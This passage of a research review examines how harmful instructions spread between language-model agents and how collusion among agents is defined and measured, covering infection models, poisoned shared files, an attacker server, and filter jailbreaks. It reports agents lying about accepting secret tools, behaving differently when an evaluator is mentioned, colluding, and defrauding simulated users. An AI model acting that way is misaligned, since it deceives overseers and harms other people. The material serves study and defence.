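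Without an attack, the process danger rate on these requests was 5.6% for CAMEL, 2.0% for AutoGen and zero for the other two.

CAMEL's results for the message-only attack are the most informative about spread, because only the task specifier reads the user's own message. At least one agent behaved dangerously in 95% of tasks, presumably the specifier in most cases, but all three did so in only 2%. The hostile text may have spread to just one of the other two agents in more tasks than that. In AutoGen, both agents behaved dangerously in 31% of tasks, but both read the user's message, so neither needed to influence the other.

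With GPT-3.5, the joint rate fell as the agents talked, from 40% to 28% in CAMEL and from 51% to 41% in AutoGen. It should have risen if the agents were corrupting one another. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the dangerous text building up in the agents' histories triggered the base model's safety training. Results varied by base model on a smaller set of 60 harmless tasks in AutoGen. With Vicuna-13B, an open-weight model, the joint rate rose from 77% in the first round to 90% in the third. With GPT-4 Turbo, at least one agent behaved dangerously in 83% of the tasks, but the two agents never did so in the same round.

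The two studies show that a corrupted role prompt produces harmful output in all of these systems. They provide much less evidence that one agent corrupts another, and the best evidence for this comes from the ChatDev runs in which only one role was corrupted.

### An equation for infection

*Agent Smith* (Gu, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) treats spread between agents as an epidemic. Its agents run on LLaVA-1.5, an open-weight model that reads images as well as text, and each keeps a short history of its chats and an album of recent images. In each round, the software randomly divides the agents into questioners and answerers and pairs them up. The questioner sends a question with an image from its album, and the answerer stores the image in its own. The attacker plants an image in one agent's album, altered so that agents holding it tend to choose it when they ask questions and to produce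 a harmful text the attacker selected in advance.

Let c be the share of agents that carry the infection, b the chance that an infected questioner infects a clean answerer, and g the chance that an infected agent recovers in a given round. A random pair consists of an infected questioner and a clean answerer with probability c(1 − c). There are half as many pairs as agents, which is why the first term contains a division by two:

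```
change in c per round = b·c·(1 − c)/2 − g·c
```

When the infection is rare, 1 − c is close to 1, and the infected share grows at a rate of about b/2 − g per round. It grows if b/2 is larger than g, so the threshold is b = 2g. Above the threshold, growth slows as clean agents become scarce, and it stops when the two terms are equal, at c = 1 − 2g/b. Two examples:

```
b = 0.8,  g = 0.1:   0.8/2 − 0.1  = +0.30     settles at 1 − 0.2/0.8 = 0.75
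b = 0.15, g = 0.1:   0.15/2 − 0.1 = −0.025    dies out
```

In the first example, the infected share grows by about 30% a round at the start and settles at three quarters of the agents. In the second, it shrinks by 2.5% a round. Because early growth is exponential, the size of the population makes surprisingly little difference to how long the infection takes to spread. With b = 0.8 and g = 0.1, an infection that starts with one agent reaches half of a population of a thousand in 27 rounds, and half of a population of a million in about 53.

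In the simulations with 256 agents, 81% to 91% of the agents were producing the harmful text in round 16, depending on the type of attack and how varied the chats were. The paper is best known for a run with a million agents, nearly all of which had produced the text before round 32. To save computation, Gu and colleagues started this run with the image in 1,024 albums, although the title and abstract suggest that it began with a single infected agent. The run therefore shows growth by a factor of about a thousand.

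An agent recovers when new images push the altered one out of its album, so smaller albums raise g. When the researchers cut the albums from ten images to two, the infected share at round 16 fell from 78% to 54% in one setting, but it still reached 90% by about round 23. In some failed attacks, the image spread widely, but the agents that held it stopped producing the exact harmful text.

The value of b was high because the software copied the image exactly from one album to the next, so no agent had to agree to pass it on or describe it in its own words. When the researchers instead gave one agent a written prompt meant to persuade agents to produce and spread harmful content, the prompt infected none of them. The simulations are therefore weak evidence about the four libraries, in which agents mostly exchange text that a model has rewritten.

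### The same infection in a chain, a pool and a group chat

None of the libraries pairs agents at random, so to work out the effect of their conversation patterns, we keep b and change who reads which message. The figures below are derived from the designs in the original papers, and nobody has measured them. They assume that there are five agents and that the first to act carries a harmful instruction. Each time a clean agent reads an infected message, it adopts the instruction with probability b, independently of earlier readings. No agent recovers during the run. In ChatDev, each of the five subtasks counts as one agent.

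| Pattern | Average number of the other four infected | b = 0.8 | b = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatDev's chain, whole run | b + b² + b³ + b⁴ | 2.4 | 0.2 |
| MetaGPT's pool, if all four read the first document | 4b | 3.2 | 0.6 |
| AutoGen's group chat, after one infected message | 4b | 3.2 | 0.6 |
| AutoGen's group chat, after three infected messages | 4(1 − (1 − b)³) | 4.0 | 1.5 |

In the chain, the instruction moves one subtask at a time and reaches the last one with probability 0.8⁴, or 41%. If any subtask drops the instruction, the infection ends. The instruction also can't move backwards, so a corrupted reviewer can affect only the system test. The chain has no epidemic threshold because each handoff happens once, so the infection can't multiply.

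In MetaGPT, every later role can read the first document directly from the pool. Reading a second infected document as well raises the probability that a role adopts the instruction from 80% to 96%. Infected documents stay in the pool after agents have read them, so an agent that drops the instruction may pick it up again later. Resetting the agents without cleaning the pool leaves the infected documents in place.

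The group chat is fastest, since one message reaches everybody. It also has a lower threshold. Suppose that the group is large and the manager picks speakers at random. The next speaker is infected with probability c and reaches all the clean agents at once:

```
change in c per message = b·c·(1 − c) − g·c
```

The infection now grows if b is larger than g, whereas under random pairing b had to be larger than 2g. With b = 0.15 and g = 0.1, it died out under random pairing. Here, if g is the chance of recovery per message, it grows by about 5% per message at first and settles at one third of the group. In practice g may be lower, because AutoGen keeps the infected message in every member's history.

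The libraries would not all have the same b. ChatDev's short summaries and MetaGPT's prescribed headings leave less room for a stray instruction than a free conversation does. *Don't Trust Your Upstream* (2025) tested a calculation of this general kind in Magentic-One, with GPT-4o as the base model. Compromised agents broadcast hostile instructions, and the researchers compared each agent's contamination with a graph model's prediction. Across five topologies, the graph model predicted the pattern correctly but slightly overestimated the amount of contamination, probably because the instructions lost some of their meaning when agents reworded them.

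### Ideas that agents pass on in their own words

Text can spread without help from the software. According to *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026), Lee and Tiwari's *Prompt Infection* (2024) showed that malicious instructions can pass through direct messages between models in a multi-agent system.

More recent experiments use much more capable models. Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Mind Viruses*, studied ideas that cause the agents adopting them to pass them on. The ideas ranged from a love of whales to the supremacy of AI over humans. Six coding agents shared a project, a file system and private messages. One agent had a role prompt that promoted the idea, and that agent could only send messages. The other five had ordinary role prompts, so this experiment does separate spread from the effect of a corrupted prompt. After 30 turns, a judge model read each agent's memory file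 and counted the agent as infected only if the file clearly advocated the idea.

The idea of AI supremacy spread among agents running on Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen 3.5 32B, but not among those on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4. Harmless ideas spread much more widely. In one run, Haiku agents began to write software for translating whale calls and planned to contact whale researchers, but could not because they had no email. The most serious actions were rare. When Gemini agents were infected with AI supremacy, they sent a network command in one of 20 trials, but more often wrote scripts or files to preserve the idea.

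Few agents adopted the idea when the infected agent could write to only one colleague, who could write to the rest. This may be partly because the researchers had refined the role prompts in teams where the infected agent could reach everyone. Even so, much of the spread in those teams came from one agent that kept repeating its message, so the chain calculation above would overstate the danger if it used a value of b from such a team.

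Papadopoulos and colleagues then tested longer chains. Pairs of agents met briefly and lost their conversation afterwards, so an idea could survive only in the files they kept. With role prompts refined for this setting, some ideas lasted ten handoffs almost intact, while others kept spreading but changed in content. For example, a message about American dominance turned into a note about how the agents depended on their Linux computers. A count of infected agents would have shown no decline, even though the original idea was gone. Experiments that measure only how far an idea spreads may therefore overstate how much harm reaches later agents.

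### Shared files

Hostile text can also spread between agents that never exchange messages. In *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026), each simulated user has a personal assistant with a private memory, and the assistants can't contact one another. The users exchange reports, notes and code, and ask their assistants to read or write them. An assistant that reads a file containing hostile instructions may store them in memory and later write them into an unrelated file that another user's assistant reads.

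The researchers built 36 such worlds with 3 to 12 assistants each, placed one poisoned file in each, and ran every world twice per base model. They also built three larger worlds, each with 30 assistants and three poisoned files, and ran these once per model. The assistants ran in OpenClaw, an open-source program for personal assistants. A judge model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, labelled the memories and files, and a manual audit found no errors in its labels. In the table, an assistant is infected if its memory contains the attacker's goal.

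| Base model | Infected, small worlds | Runs reaching a fourth assistant in sequence | Infected, large worlds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 38% | 24% | 60–80% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 47% | 44% | 77–97% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 85% | 61% | 90–100% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 98% | 76% | 90–100% |

The study's best-known figure is now 60–80%. Wang and colleagues, for instance, write in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* that hostile content in shared files reached 60–80% of agents over up to eight handoffs. That range comes from three runs, all with GPT-5.6 Luna. Two of the other models did worse in every large world, and Luna did considerably better in the small ones.

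The attack also used a server run by the attacker, because instructions degrade when assistants summarise them. Infected assistants sent the server the files they wrote, and it put a complete copy of the hostile text back into each one. The researchers stress that the assistants had already written the goal into the files from memory before they contacted the server. But the server reversed much of the loss of meaning that limited the spread of ideas in *Mind Viruses*, so the results do not show how often text spreads when agents pass it on unaided.

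A clean assistant that read an infected file usually adopted the goal (69% of the time with Luna and every time with DeepSeek). But only 18% to 55% of the files that clean assistants read carried the instructions, depending on the model, so the spread was limited mainly by contact between users. Infections in the large worlds grew roughly linearly, by about one assistant every two time steps, whereas random pairing would have produced exponential growth at first.

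A few files and assistants caused most of the spread. Over half of the infected assistants infected no others, and the most active fifth caused 69% of the transmissions. In one DeepSeek run, a single file kept infecting assistants that read it for 41 time steps and led, directly or through other assistants, to 22 of the run's 30 infections. The calculation for MetaGPT's pool suggests this same effect, in which a document outlasts any change in the agents that read it.

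The attack was more expensive to prepare against stronger models. A human-supervised AI agent searched for wording that would spread, and needed 4,002 trial jobs to succeed with Luna. The researchers stopped the search on Grok 4.6 after 571 jobs because of the cost. By then the attack was getting past the first assistant in about a fifth of runs, much as it had with Luna at a similar stage, so they do not regard Grok as immune.

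### Defences and what they cost

A defence can stop hostile text from entering the system, make agents less likely to adopt it, or clean agents that have already adopted it. Zhang and colleagues tried all three approaches in AutoGen on their smaller set of tasks. As an input filter, GPT-4 caught 95% of the attacks that accompanied dangerous requests but only 17% of those that accompanied harmless ones. A simple jailbreak aimed at the filter reduced these figures to 6% and 0%. Llama Guard, Meta's model for detecting unsafe content, caught 49% and 2%.

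Two additional agents did better. A "police" agent, which criticised dangerous output, cut the joint danger rate on harmless tasks in the third round from 45% to 15%, though at least one agent still behaved dangerously in every task. A "doctor" agent gave the others a psychological questionnaire and rewrote the role prompts of those with alarming scores. It lowered the process danger rate from 100% to 22% and the joint rate to zero. Because the doctor repaired corrupted prompts, its success is little evidence that it could stop an instruction on its way between agents. The published results for these defences are danger rates, which do not measure whether the agents still did their work properly, so an agent that refused everything would get a perfect score.

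A filter for harmful content would also miss attacks whose text looks harmless. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes one, called CORBA, that stops useful work by making agents message one another endlessly.

The easiest defence is to warn the agents. Papadopoulos and colleagues found that adding a short warning about self-spreading ideas to the role prompt made agents almost completely immune to them. But the developer has to anticipate the problem, as with the role prompts in the previous section that told agents to expect a malicious colleague. Warned agents may also distrust legitimate instructions. According to *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, the earlier study *Multi-Agent Security Tax* found that defences that reduced the spread of malicious instructions could also impair collaboration.

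Checks at the boundaries between agents can contain an infection without preventing it. *Persistent Semantic Entities in Tool-Augmented LLM Systems* (2026) reports on a chain of four GPT-4o-mini agents in which the researchers contaminated only the first. With a check on the agents' shared registry, at least one agent showed contamination in 60% of 100 runs, but the final output never did. Checking the sender's identity is much less useful because, as *MESA* (2026) points out, it can confirm which agent sent a message but not whether someone has compromised that agent.

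*Share-Borne AI Virus* gives one of the few measurements of a defense's drawbacks. A classifier that looked for instructions from someone other than the user flagged every infected memory from the main attack. It also flagged 4 of 24 harmless memories that resembled instructions, though these were deliberately difficult examples, so the rate for ordinary memories is probably lower. The classifier could wrongly flag a memory such as "always send the weekly report to the finance team", and an assistant that lost it would do its job worse. Limiting the assistant to an approved list of outside addresses would cut off the attacker's server, but the user would have to approve any new service the assistant needs.

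Protecting a single agent or channel may not protect the group. Wang and colleagues cite work on CaMeL, a security design unrelated to the CAMEL library. CaMeL keeps untrusted data from controlling what an agent does, but this guarantee no longer holds when the agent calls another agent as a tool. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes agents whose role prompts contained harmful goals. The agents normally passed these goals on through a memory tool, but when the researchers disabled it, some used shared files instead.

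The infection equation gives a rough estimate of how many transmissions a defence has to block. With b = 0.8 and g = 0.1, a filter would have to block three quarters of transmissions, bringing b down to 0.2, to end an epidemic among randomly paired agents. In a large group chat, it would have to block seven eighths, bringing b down to 0.1. Where a few documents have many readers, as in the simulated offices, screening those documents first would probably prevent more infections per legitimate instruction wrongly blocked than screening every message equally.

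## How collusion between agents is defined and measured

Collusion requires at least two agents that coordinate at the expense of others, whereas a harmful instruction can spread through a group from a single corrupted agent. The loss to the other agents is fairly easy to measure, but the same loss can occur in runs without collusion.

### Four ways to divide three tasks

Suppose agents A, B and C must divide a bug fix, a set of tests and a user guide among themselves. Each agent earns a different number of points for each task, and if two agents choose the same task, each loses 4 points.

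| | Bug fix | Tests | User guide |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 7 | 3 |
| B | 2 | 5 | 6 |
| C | 1 | 4 | 9 |

The best division gives A the bug fix, B the tests and C the guide, for a total of 19. The next table compares four invented runs.

| Run | A | B | C | Total | Loss | Coalition advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cooperation | Bug fix, 5 | Tests, 5 | Guide, 9 | 19 | 0 | 0 |
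| Collusion | Tests, 7 | Guide, 6 | Bug fix, 1 | 14 | 5 | 4 |
| Miscoordination | Tests, 3 | Tests, 1 | Guide, 9 | 13 | 6 | −1.5 |
| A deceives B | Tests, 7 | Guide, 6 | Bug fix, 1 | 14 | 5 | 4 |

In the first run, A and B agree in a private message that A will fix the bug and B will write the tests. C can't read the message but loses nothing by it, so this is a borderline case of cooperation. In the second run, A and B use the same private channel to reserve the tasks with the highest rewards for them. They announce their claims early, and C takes the bug fix to avoid a clash. In the third, A and B misunderstand each other and both write tests. In the fourth, A falsely tells B that C has asked for the bug fix, and B believes this and takes the guide. Only A has a goal of its own here, so A has misled B rather than colluded with it.

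The last column uses a measure from Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *COLOSSEUM*, which is based on regret:

```
regret of an agent  = the most it could have earned by changing only its own choice
                      − what it earned
coalition advantage = average regret outside the coalition
                      − average regret inside it
```

In the second run, C earned 1 point but could have earned 5 by writing the guide despite the clash, so its regret is 4. A and B could not have done better, so the coalition advantage is 4. In the third run, A could have earned 2 more points and B 1 more, while C had no regret, so the advantage is −1.5. The accident hurt the team more than the collusion did, but it did not favour A and B. These numbers distinguish the two runs, but someone has to read the messages to tell collusion from A's deception of B, because the agents' choices are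 identical in both cases.

The formal definitions differ on this point. Nakamura and colleagues describe collusion as coordination by at least two agents that steers a system away from its intended objective. But their formula requires only that the coalition's choices lower the team's total by at least some amount Δ, and the accident in the third run would meet it for any Δ up to 6. The definition that Foxabbott and colleagues proposed in 2023 doesn't mention coordination or intention. *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (Zeng and Rudzicz, 2026) restates it as follows. Collusion is weak if every colluder does better than under a baseline and every victim does worse. The second and fourth runs both meet this standard. Strong collusion also requires that no player could gain by changing its own strategy alone, in either the baseline or the collusive case. C could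 gain, so neither run qualifies as strong.

### Colosseum: instructions, messages and actions

Nakamura and colleagues represent an agent's loyalties by a weight λ. An agent with weight 0 cares only about the team's total, and one with weight 1 only about its coalition's:

```
agent's objective = (1 − λ) × team total + λ × coalition total

best division:       19(1 − λ) + 10λ = 19 − 9λ
collusive division:  14(1 − λ) + 13λ = 14 − λ
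equal when λ = 5/8 = 0.625
```

In the example, A and B should keep to the best division if their weight is below 0.625 and collude if it is above. The role prompt sets the specified weight, while the empirical weight is the one the agents' behaviour implies. If A and B have ordinary prompts (specified weight 0) but choose the collusive division, they behave like agents with a weight above 0.625. Nakamura and colleagues call this unprompted collusion. If the prompt tells A and B to care only about each other and they still choose the best division, they have at most attempted to collude. One choice gives only a range for the empirical weight, and the researchers do not calculate its value. They use regret to detect collusion in actions and a judge model's scores to detect it in messages. Collusion is direct if it appears in both, attempted if it appears only in messages, and hidden if it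 appears only in actions.

The experiments ran in Terrarium, a library in which agents write to shared boards. Agents take turns discussing a plan, then each commits to its choices through tool calls. The tasks were allocating software tickets, scheduling hospital patients and supplies, and arranging meetings. For the main test, the researchers ran 19 models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4.1 mini, with ten random seeds and two runs per seed. They gave two randomly chosen agents a private channel, described it neutrally and left the role prompts unchanged. In a second condition, they prompted the pair to maximise their joint reward. They compared both conditions with runs that had only a public channel.

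GPT-5.4 scored the messages for collusion from 0 to 5. Three people also rated 36 of the transcripts. The rank correlation between GPT-5.4's scores and the median human rating was between 0.37 and 0.67, depending on the prompt GPT-5.4 was given. GPT-5.4 agreed with the human consensus about as well as an individual human rater did.

With ordinary prompts, the coalition advantage rose with the private channel in 11 of the 19 models. This is weak evidence of an effect, because if each model were equally likely to go up or down, 11 or more would rise about a third of the time. With prompts to collude, it rose in 15, and 15 or more would rise by chance only about 1% of the time. In a paired test in the appendix, the private channel raised the judge's score by an average of 0.51 points (95% confidence interval 0.35 to 0.71), but the change in coalition advantage, 0.31, was not clearly different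 from zero (−0.52 to 1.19).

The abstract's claim that most models have a propensity to collude is therefore based mainly on what the agents wrote. Half a point is also a small change on this scale, where 1 means very weak hints and 2 means mild coordination that could be normal cooperation. In the paper's example of an unprompted exchange, an agent claims a task that suits it and suggests avoiding duplicate work, much like A and B in the first run above. The best evidence of unprompted collusion in actions comes from GPT-4.1 mini, whose coalition advantage rose by 2.18 over 50 seeds (0.07 to 4.30). The researchers chose this model because it had already shown a large effect, and they call the result exploratory.

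Some agents planned to collude and failed. In the ticket task, Kimi K2 agents prompted to collude gained little, even when they could choose first and had better options available. A judge that read only the messages would overestimate the damage done by such a coalition. A simple instruction to maximise the pair's reward produced a larger coalition advantage than detailed instructions to deceive and manipulate.

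The coalition's position also mattered. In the hospital task, pairs that included the agent in charge of supplies usually got what they wanted without lowering the overall result much. Pairs of ordinary departments had fewer useful moves. This resembles the earlier finding that a faulty planner does more harm than a faulty critic.

In the persuasion experiments, the researchers connected the agents in a star, a random graph or a complete graph, which links every agent to every other. The colluders disguised bad advice as help, claimed authority, or offered favours in return. Nakamura and colleagues call the disguised advice the most consistently effective tactic. In the published averages, it lowered the colluders' regret in five of nine combinations of model and graph. Claiming authority did so at least as often, but backfired more badly. In the worst cases, claims of authority and offers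 of favours more than doubled the colluders' regret, because both colluders went after the same task. Most of these experiments used only five seeds per condition, so they give little basis for ranking the graphs.

In a separate test involving meetings, several GPT-4.1 mini agents repeated the same lie about a colleague's availability. On most of six kinds of graph, belief in the lie rose roughly in line with the number of liars, while the team's overall result suffered less. Giving every agent a reliable record of the colleague's availability reduced acceptance of false claims from 8 cases in 40 to none. Monitoring the private channel and posting suspicious messages publicly cut the coalition advantage from 3.8 to 0.4 in 40 paired runs with GPT-5.4 mini, where the prompts told two agents to collude.

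### Accepting an unfair tool

In Colosseum, the experimenter decides who has a private channel, whereas Zeng and Rudzicz let the agents decide. They used two four-player games. In *Liar's Bar*, a player lays cards face down and claims that they match a target card. Only the next player may challenge the claim, and whoever loses a challenge risks elimination. In *Cleanup*, players collect apples, which stop growing if nobody cleans a shared river, and a player can freeze a neighbour for five steps.

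An agent could accept a secret tool, either a channel or strategic hints. The standard offer disclosed that the tool was secret and unfair to the other players, and refusing carried no penalty. An agent that accepted then invited a partner, and the tool became active only if the partner also agreed. Willingness to collude could therefore be measured separately from actual alliances. GPT-4.1 accepted every offer of the channel, but only 30% of these offers led to an alliance, largely because it often invited Claude Sonnet 4.5, which always refused.

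Zeng and Rudzicz worded the offer in six ways. Besides the standard version, there was a neutral one that didn't mention unfairness, one that didn't attribute the tool to the game's designer, and one that left out only the explicit statement that the advantage was unfair. The last two raised ethical concerns, and one of them also warned of penalties. As a control, the researchers offered analysis and guidance tools that were available to all players on equal terms. Each cell in the table gives the acceptance rate for the secret channel and then for the secret hints, except in the last column, which gives the rates for the two fair tools.

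| Base model | Unfair offer | Neutral offer | Ethical concerns raised | Fair tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 100 / 100% | 100 / 100% | 81 / 83% | 100 / 100% |
| Llama-3-8B | 100 / 100% | 100 / 100% | 95 / 100% | 100 / 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100 / 100% | 100 / 100% | 62 / 55% | 100 / 100% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Mixtral-8×7B, Llama-3-70B, Llama-3.1-70B (each) | 100 / 100% | 100 / 100% | 0 / 0% | 100 / 100% |
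| Qwen2.5-72B | 0 / 0% | 58 / 90% | 0 / 0% | 100 / 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 100 / 100% | 100 / 100% | 0 / 0% | 100 / 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100 / 98% | 100 / 100% | 0 / 16% | 100 / 100% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 100 / 100% | 100 / 100% | 3 / 0% | 96 / 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 / 0% | 100 / 49% | 0 / 0% | 0 / 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 / 68% | 100 / 100% | not tested | 3 of 5 / 0 of 5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 10 / 28% | 100 / 100% | not tested | 5 of 5 / 5 of 5 |
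| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0 / 0% | 100 / 56% | not tested | 5 of 5 / 3 of 5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 100 / 0% | 100 / 100% | not tested | 5 of 5 / 5 of 5 |

Each of the smallest models received the standard offer 500 times for each tool, and each of the larger models among the original 12 received it 100 times. The four newest models, tested later and only in *Liar's Bar*, received 50 offers for each combination of tool and wording.

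Ten of the original 12 models accepted nearly every unfair offer. The other two refused, but they accepted the same tools quite often when not told they were unfair. None of the four newer models reliably accepted both unfair tools, though all four accepted every neutral offer of the channel. Claude Opus 5, for example, always took the unfair channel but never the hints. Refusal evidently depended more on how the tool was described than on what it could do. Small changes in wording could also have odd effects. Qwen2.5-7B always accepted the channel when the offer called it unfair, but only 19% of the time when it didn't.

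The researchers then let four small open-weight models continue playing with the tools, using three random seeds per condition. In *Liar's Bar*, players in an alliance with a secret channel challenged 31% of the time, compared with 98% without the tool, and their average score rose from 10.3 to 31.8 points per game. About three quarters of their 1,869 secret messages contained a promise not to challenge the partner. These agents coordinated and profited while the other players' average fell from 3.9 to 3.1, so both their messages and their actions clearly show collusion. The results for the hints are weaker evidence because the hints included instructions not to challenge partners.

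After the four newer models accepted a tool, Zeng and Rudzicz also asked them to report whether they had done so. Claude Sonnet 5 falsely denied accepting a secret tool every time the observer could see only its report. The two OpenAI models sometimes did the same, and Claude Opus 5 never did. Sonnet 5 usually denied accepting the fair tools as well in that condition, so its denials can't simply be a way to hide wrongdoing. Because of such denials, experimenters should take adoption rates from the system's records rather than from agents' reports.

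### Fraud on a simulated social network

In *When AI Agents Collude Online*, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2025) placed 10 malicious agents among 100 ordinary users on a simulated social network. They gave the malicious agents a common prompt to deceive as many users as possible into transferring money. These agents could post, comment, send private messages and recognise one another's posts. Qwen-2.5-32B generated the ordinary users in the main experiments.

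With DeepSeek-R1 as their base model, the malicious agents defrauded 41% of the users. When the researchers removed the agents' ability to share information privately and coordinate, the figure fell to 17%. The agents' fraudulent goal was the same in both cases, so the comparison measures what coordination adds. Agents based on other models defrauded fewer users: 17% with Claude Sonnet 4, 11% with DeepSeek-V3 and 4% with GPT-4o. Llama-3.1-405B often took no action, but the other models rarely refused.

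The paper reports no repeated runs or error bars for these rates. DeepSeek-V3's result in the same basic set-up varies between 11% and 18% across the paper, so small differences between models mean little. The gap between 41% and 17% is probably too large for such variation to explain.

Ren and colleagues also tried to measure collusion by checking how often fraudsters contacted the same users in private. Among users who dealt privately with DeepSeek-R1's fraudsters, 41% had contact with at least two of them, compared with 6% for DeepSeek-V3. But ten agents that never coordinated might also converge on the same gullible users, and the paper does not estimate how often that would happen. The researchers reused MAST to label how the fraudsters' teamwork broke down. Most models repeated steps, failed to recognize when to stop, or drifted from the task. DeepSeek-R1 made these mistakes less than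 the others, which is worse for the people its fraudsters target.

The simulator, OASIS, appears to come from the open-source community that grew out of CAMEL, although Ren and colleagues do not mention a connection. A connection would make little difference to the findings, because CAMEL's role-playing design has two agents take turns working on a task, whereas OASIS has a crowd of users and a recommendation system that decides which posts they read.

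### Prices that rise without messages

Agents can also harm others together without messaging each other. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two GPT-4 agents set prices for competing firms over 300 periods. Each agent read both firms' past prices, its own sales and profits, and notes it had written to itself. Its prompt set the goal of maximising long-run profit and did not mention collusion. The agents could communicate only through their prices.

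The paper's demand formula gives the price to expect from competition and the price that a single owner of both firms would choose. With a production cost of 1 and a common price p, let s be the share of potential customers who buy from each firm:

```
s = e^((2 − p)/0.25) / (2·e^((2 − p)/0.25) + 1)

competition:  p = 1 + 0.25/(1 − s)     gives p ≈ 1.47
monopoly:     p = 1 + 0.25/(1 − 2s)    gives p ≈ 1.92
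```

Fish and colleagues ran each of two prompts 21 times. One prompt included a reminder that a lower price usually sells more, and the average final price was 1.69, about halfway between competition and monopoly. The other included repeated instructions not to undermine profitability, and it led to clearly higher prices and profits close to a monopoly's. Neither prompt reads as an instruction to fix prices. A follow-up in February 2026 used GPT-5.2 with the second prompt and ended at an average price of 1.79, about 70% of the way to the monopoly price, so the effect persisted with a much newer model.

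Two further tests make it less likely that prices were high because the agents were poor at competing. With the second prompt, an agent tended to follow its rival's price cuts and increases, as one would expect if each was punishing the other's cuts and rewarding its increases. The researchers also went back to earlier points in the runs and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war, which raised its prices slightly on average. Sentences about undercutting the rival lowered them by a similar amount.

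Whether this counts as collusion depends on the definition. Fish and colleagues use a broad one, under which learning algorithms collude if they produce prices above the competitive level without anyone having designed them to. The outcome also fits the weak definition above if customers count as victims, since the firms gain and the customers lose. But a judge model that looks for collusion in messages would miss it, because there are no messages. In other research, the coordination is hidden inside innocent-looking text, so such a judge would have messages to read but would still miss the collusion.

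*Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024) found a similar pattern when firms choose quantities instead of prices, with the agents dividing the products between them. According to *Institutional AI* (2026), they did so without direct messages. Markets with more varied agents may be less prone to collusion. Fish and colleagues still found high prices when the two firms used different prompts, though the agent that undercut more earned more. In the theoretical model of *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), high prices are harder to sustain when one agent is less patient than the other. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) points out that most research on pricing algorithms concerns two firms, although collusion is harder to sustain with more firms.

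### How much of this comes from the four libraries

None of these experiments ran in CAMEL, ChatDev, MetaGPT or AutoGen. Nakamura and colleagues used Terrarium, Ren and colleagues used OASIS, and the other two teams built their own games and markets. The four libraries were probably impractical for this work. Measuring regret requires knowing what each agent could have earned, and a request to program a Tic-Tac-Toe game comes with no such scores. Agents in these libraries also normally share one task and have no separate rewards to collude over.

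The conditions for collusion would be easy to create in open multi-agent libraries. ChatDev's programmer and reviewer already talk in a dialogue that later phases never read, which is close to a private channel. An experimenter could reward both agents for every approved function, then test the approved code with a fixed program. In an AutoGen group chat, every member would read the same exchange, so an agreement to approve bad code would be easier to notice. These are inferences from the designs. The evidence so far supports the claim that language-model agents can collude when they have separate rewards and a means of coordination, but there is very little evidence about how often a programmer and a reviewer do so in practice.

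### Did the experimenters invite it?

One objection is that the agents only did what they were set up to do. *Liar's Bar* rewards deception, offering agents a secret channel implies that they should use it, and the fraudster agents in Ren and colleagues' study were following direct orders. On this view, the experiments measure obedience or skill at games, and calling the behaviour "collusion" adds no information.

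The objection is largely correct for the fraud simulation. The agents have the fraudulent goal in every condition, so we can't infer from the results whether they would choose it themselves. Most of the models did comply, and coordination made the fraud more effective.

Zeng and Rudzicz tested two possible explanations for the agents' behaviour. When they removed the instruction to maximise points and survival, all eight open-weight models behaved as before, but GPT-4.1's acceptance of the hints fell from 100% to 14% and DeepSeek-R1's from 100% to 24%. The instruction therefore explains much of the result for these two models. Agents may also have accepted because the game's designer had offered the tool, which would make it part of the rules. Removing the designer from the offer made little difference to most models, but GPT-4.1 then accepted the channel only 52% of the time and Qwen2.5-7B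 never did.

The fair tools test whether a model that refuses collusion simply refuses everything. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused the fair tools too, so its refusals of the unfair ones are not good evidence of a sense of fairness, whereas Qwen2.5-72B distinguished between the two. A further control tested whether these two models accept anything worded neutrally. They accepted harmless tools with neutral descriptions at most 37% of the time, less often than the secret ones. The controls rule out blanket compliance for these models, but the models may still have been playing the game as they understood it, because an agent trying to win would also prefer the more powerful tool.

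A model may also behave differently when it suspects it is being tested. Claude Sonnet 5 accepted every neutral offer of the channel until the prompt mentioned an outside evaluator. It then refused every time, even when the prompt said the evaluator could not inspect its decision. Collusion rates measured in the laboratory could therefore be too low for some models, and correcting them would require knowing what the model believed about its situation.

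The results from Fish and colleagues' pricing agents are harder to dismiss, because the agents had an ordinary commercial instruction and nobody offered them a tool. Prices stayed well above the competitive level even when the prompt mentioned the benefits of undercutting. The prompt still affected how high prices rose, and the agents were supposed to seek profit, so the experiment is stronger evidence that following a legitimate instruction can cause harm than that the agents were disloyal to the people who gave it.

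Colosseum's unprompted condition addresses the objection most directly, since the team had a common goal and nobody suggested that the pair pursue another. Without that suggestion, most of the measurable effect on actions disappeared. The remaining small rise in the judge's scores may not come from secrecy, because the private channel also gave two agents more room to talk. Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of secrecy from the effect of extra communication. The right comparison would have been an extra channel of the same size that every agent could read.

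## Whether failure patterns carry over to other libraries, tasks and models

Claims that failure categories, frequencies and causes carry over to a new system each need separate evidence. For example, a developer who reads that step repetition is the most common failure in MAST might conclude that the label will be useful for traces from a new team of agents, that step repetition will make up about one in six of the team's failure labels, or that the team will repeat steps for the same reasons as ChatDev and need the same fix.

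*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) cites Cemri and colleagues for the finding that 79% of failures come from specification and coordination rather than from the base model. That number is the combined share of the first two categories in the April 2025 version of MAST. It is a frequency and doesn't show what caused the failures. The base model may well have caused some of them, such as disobeying the task.

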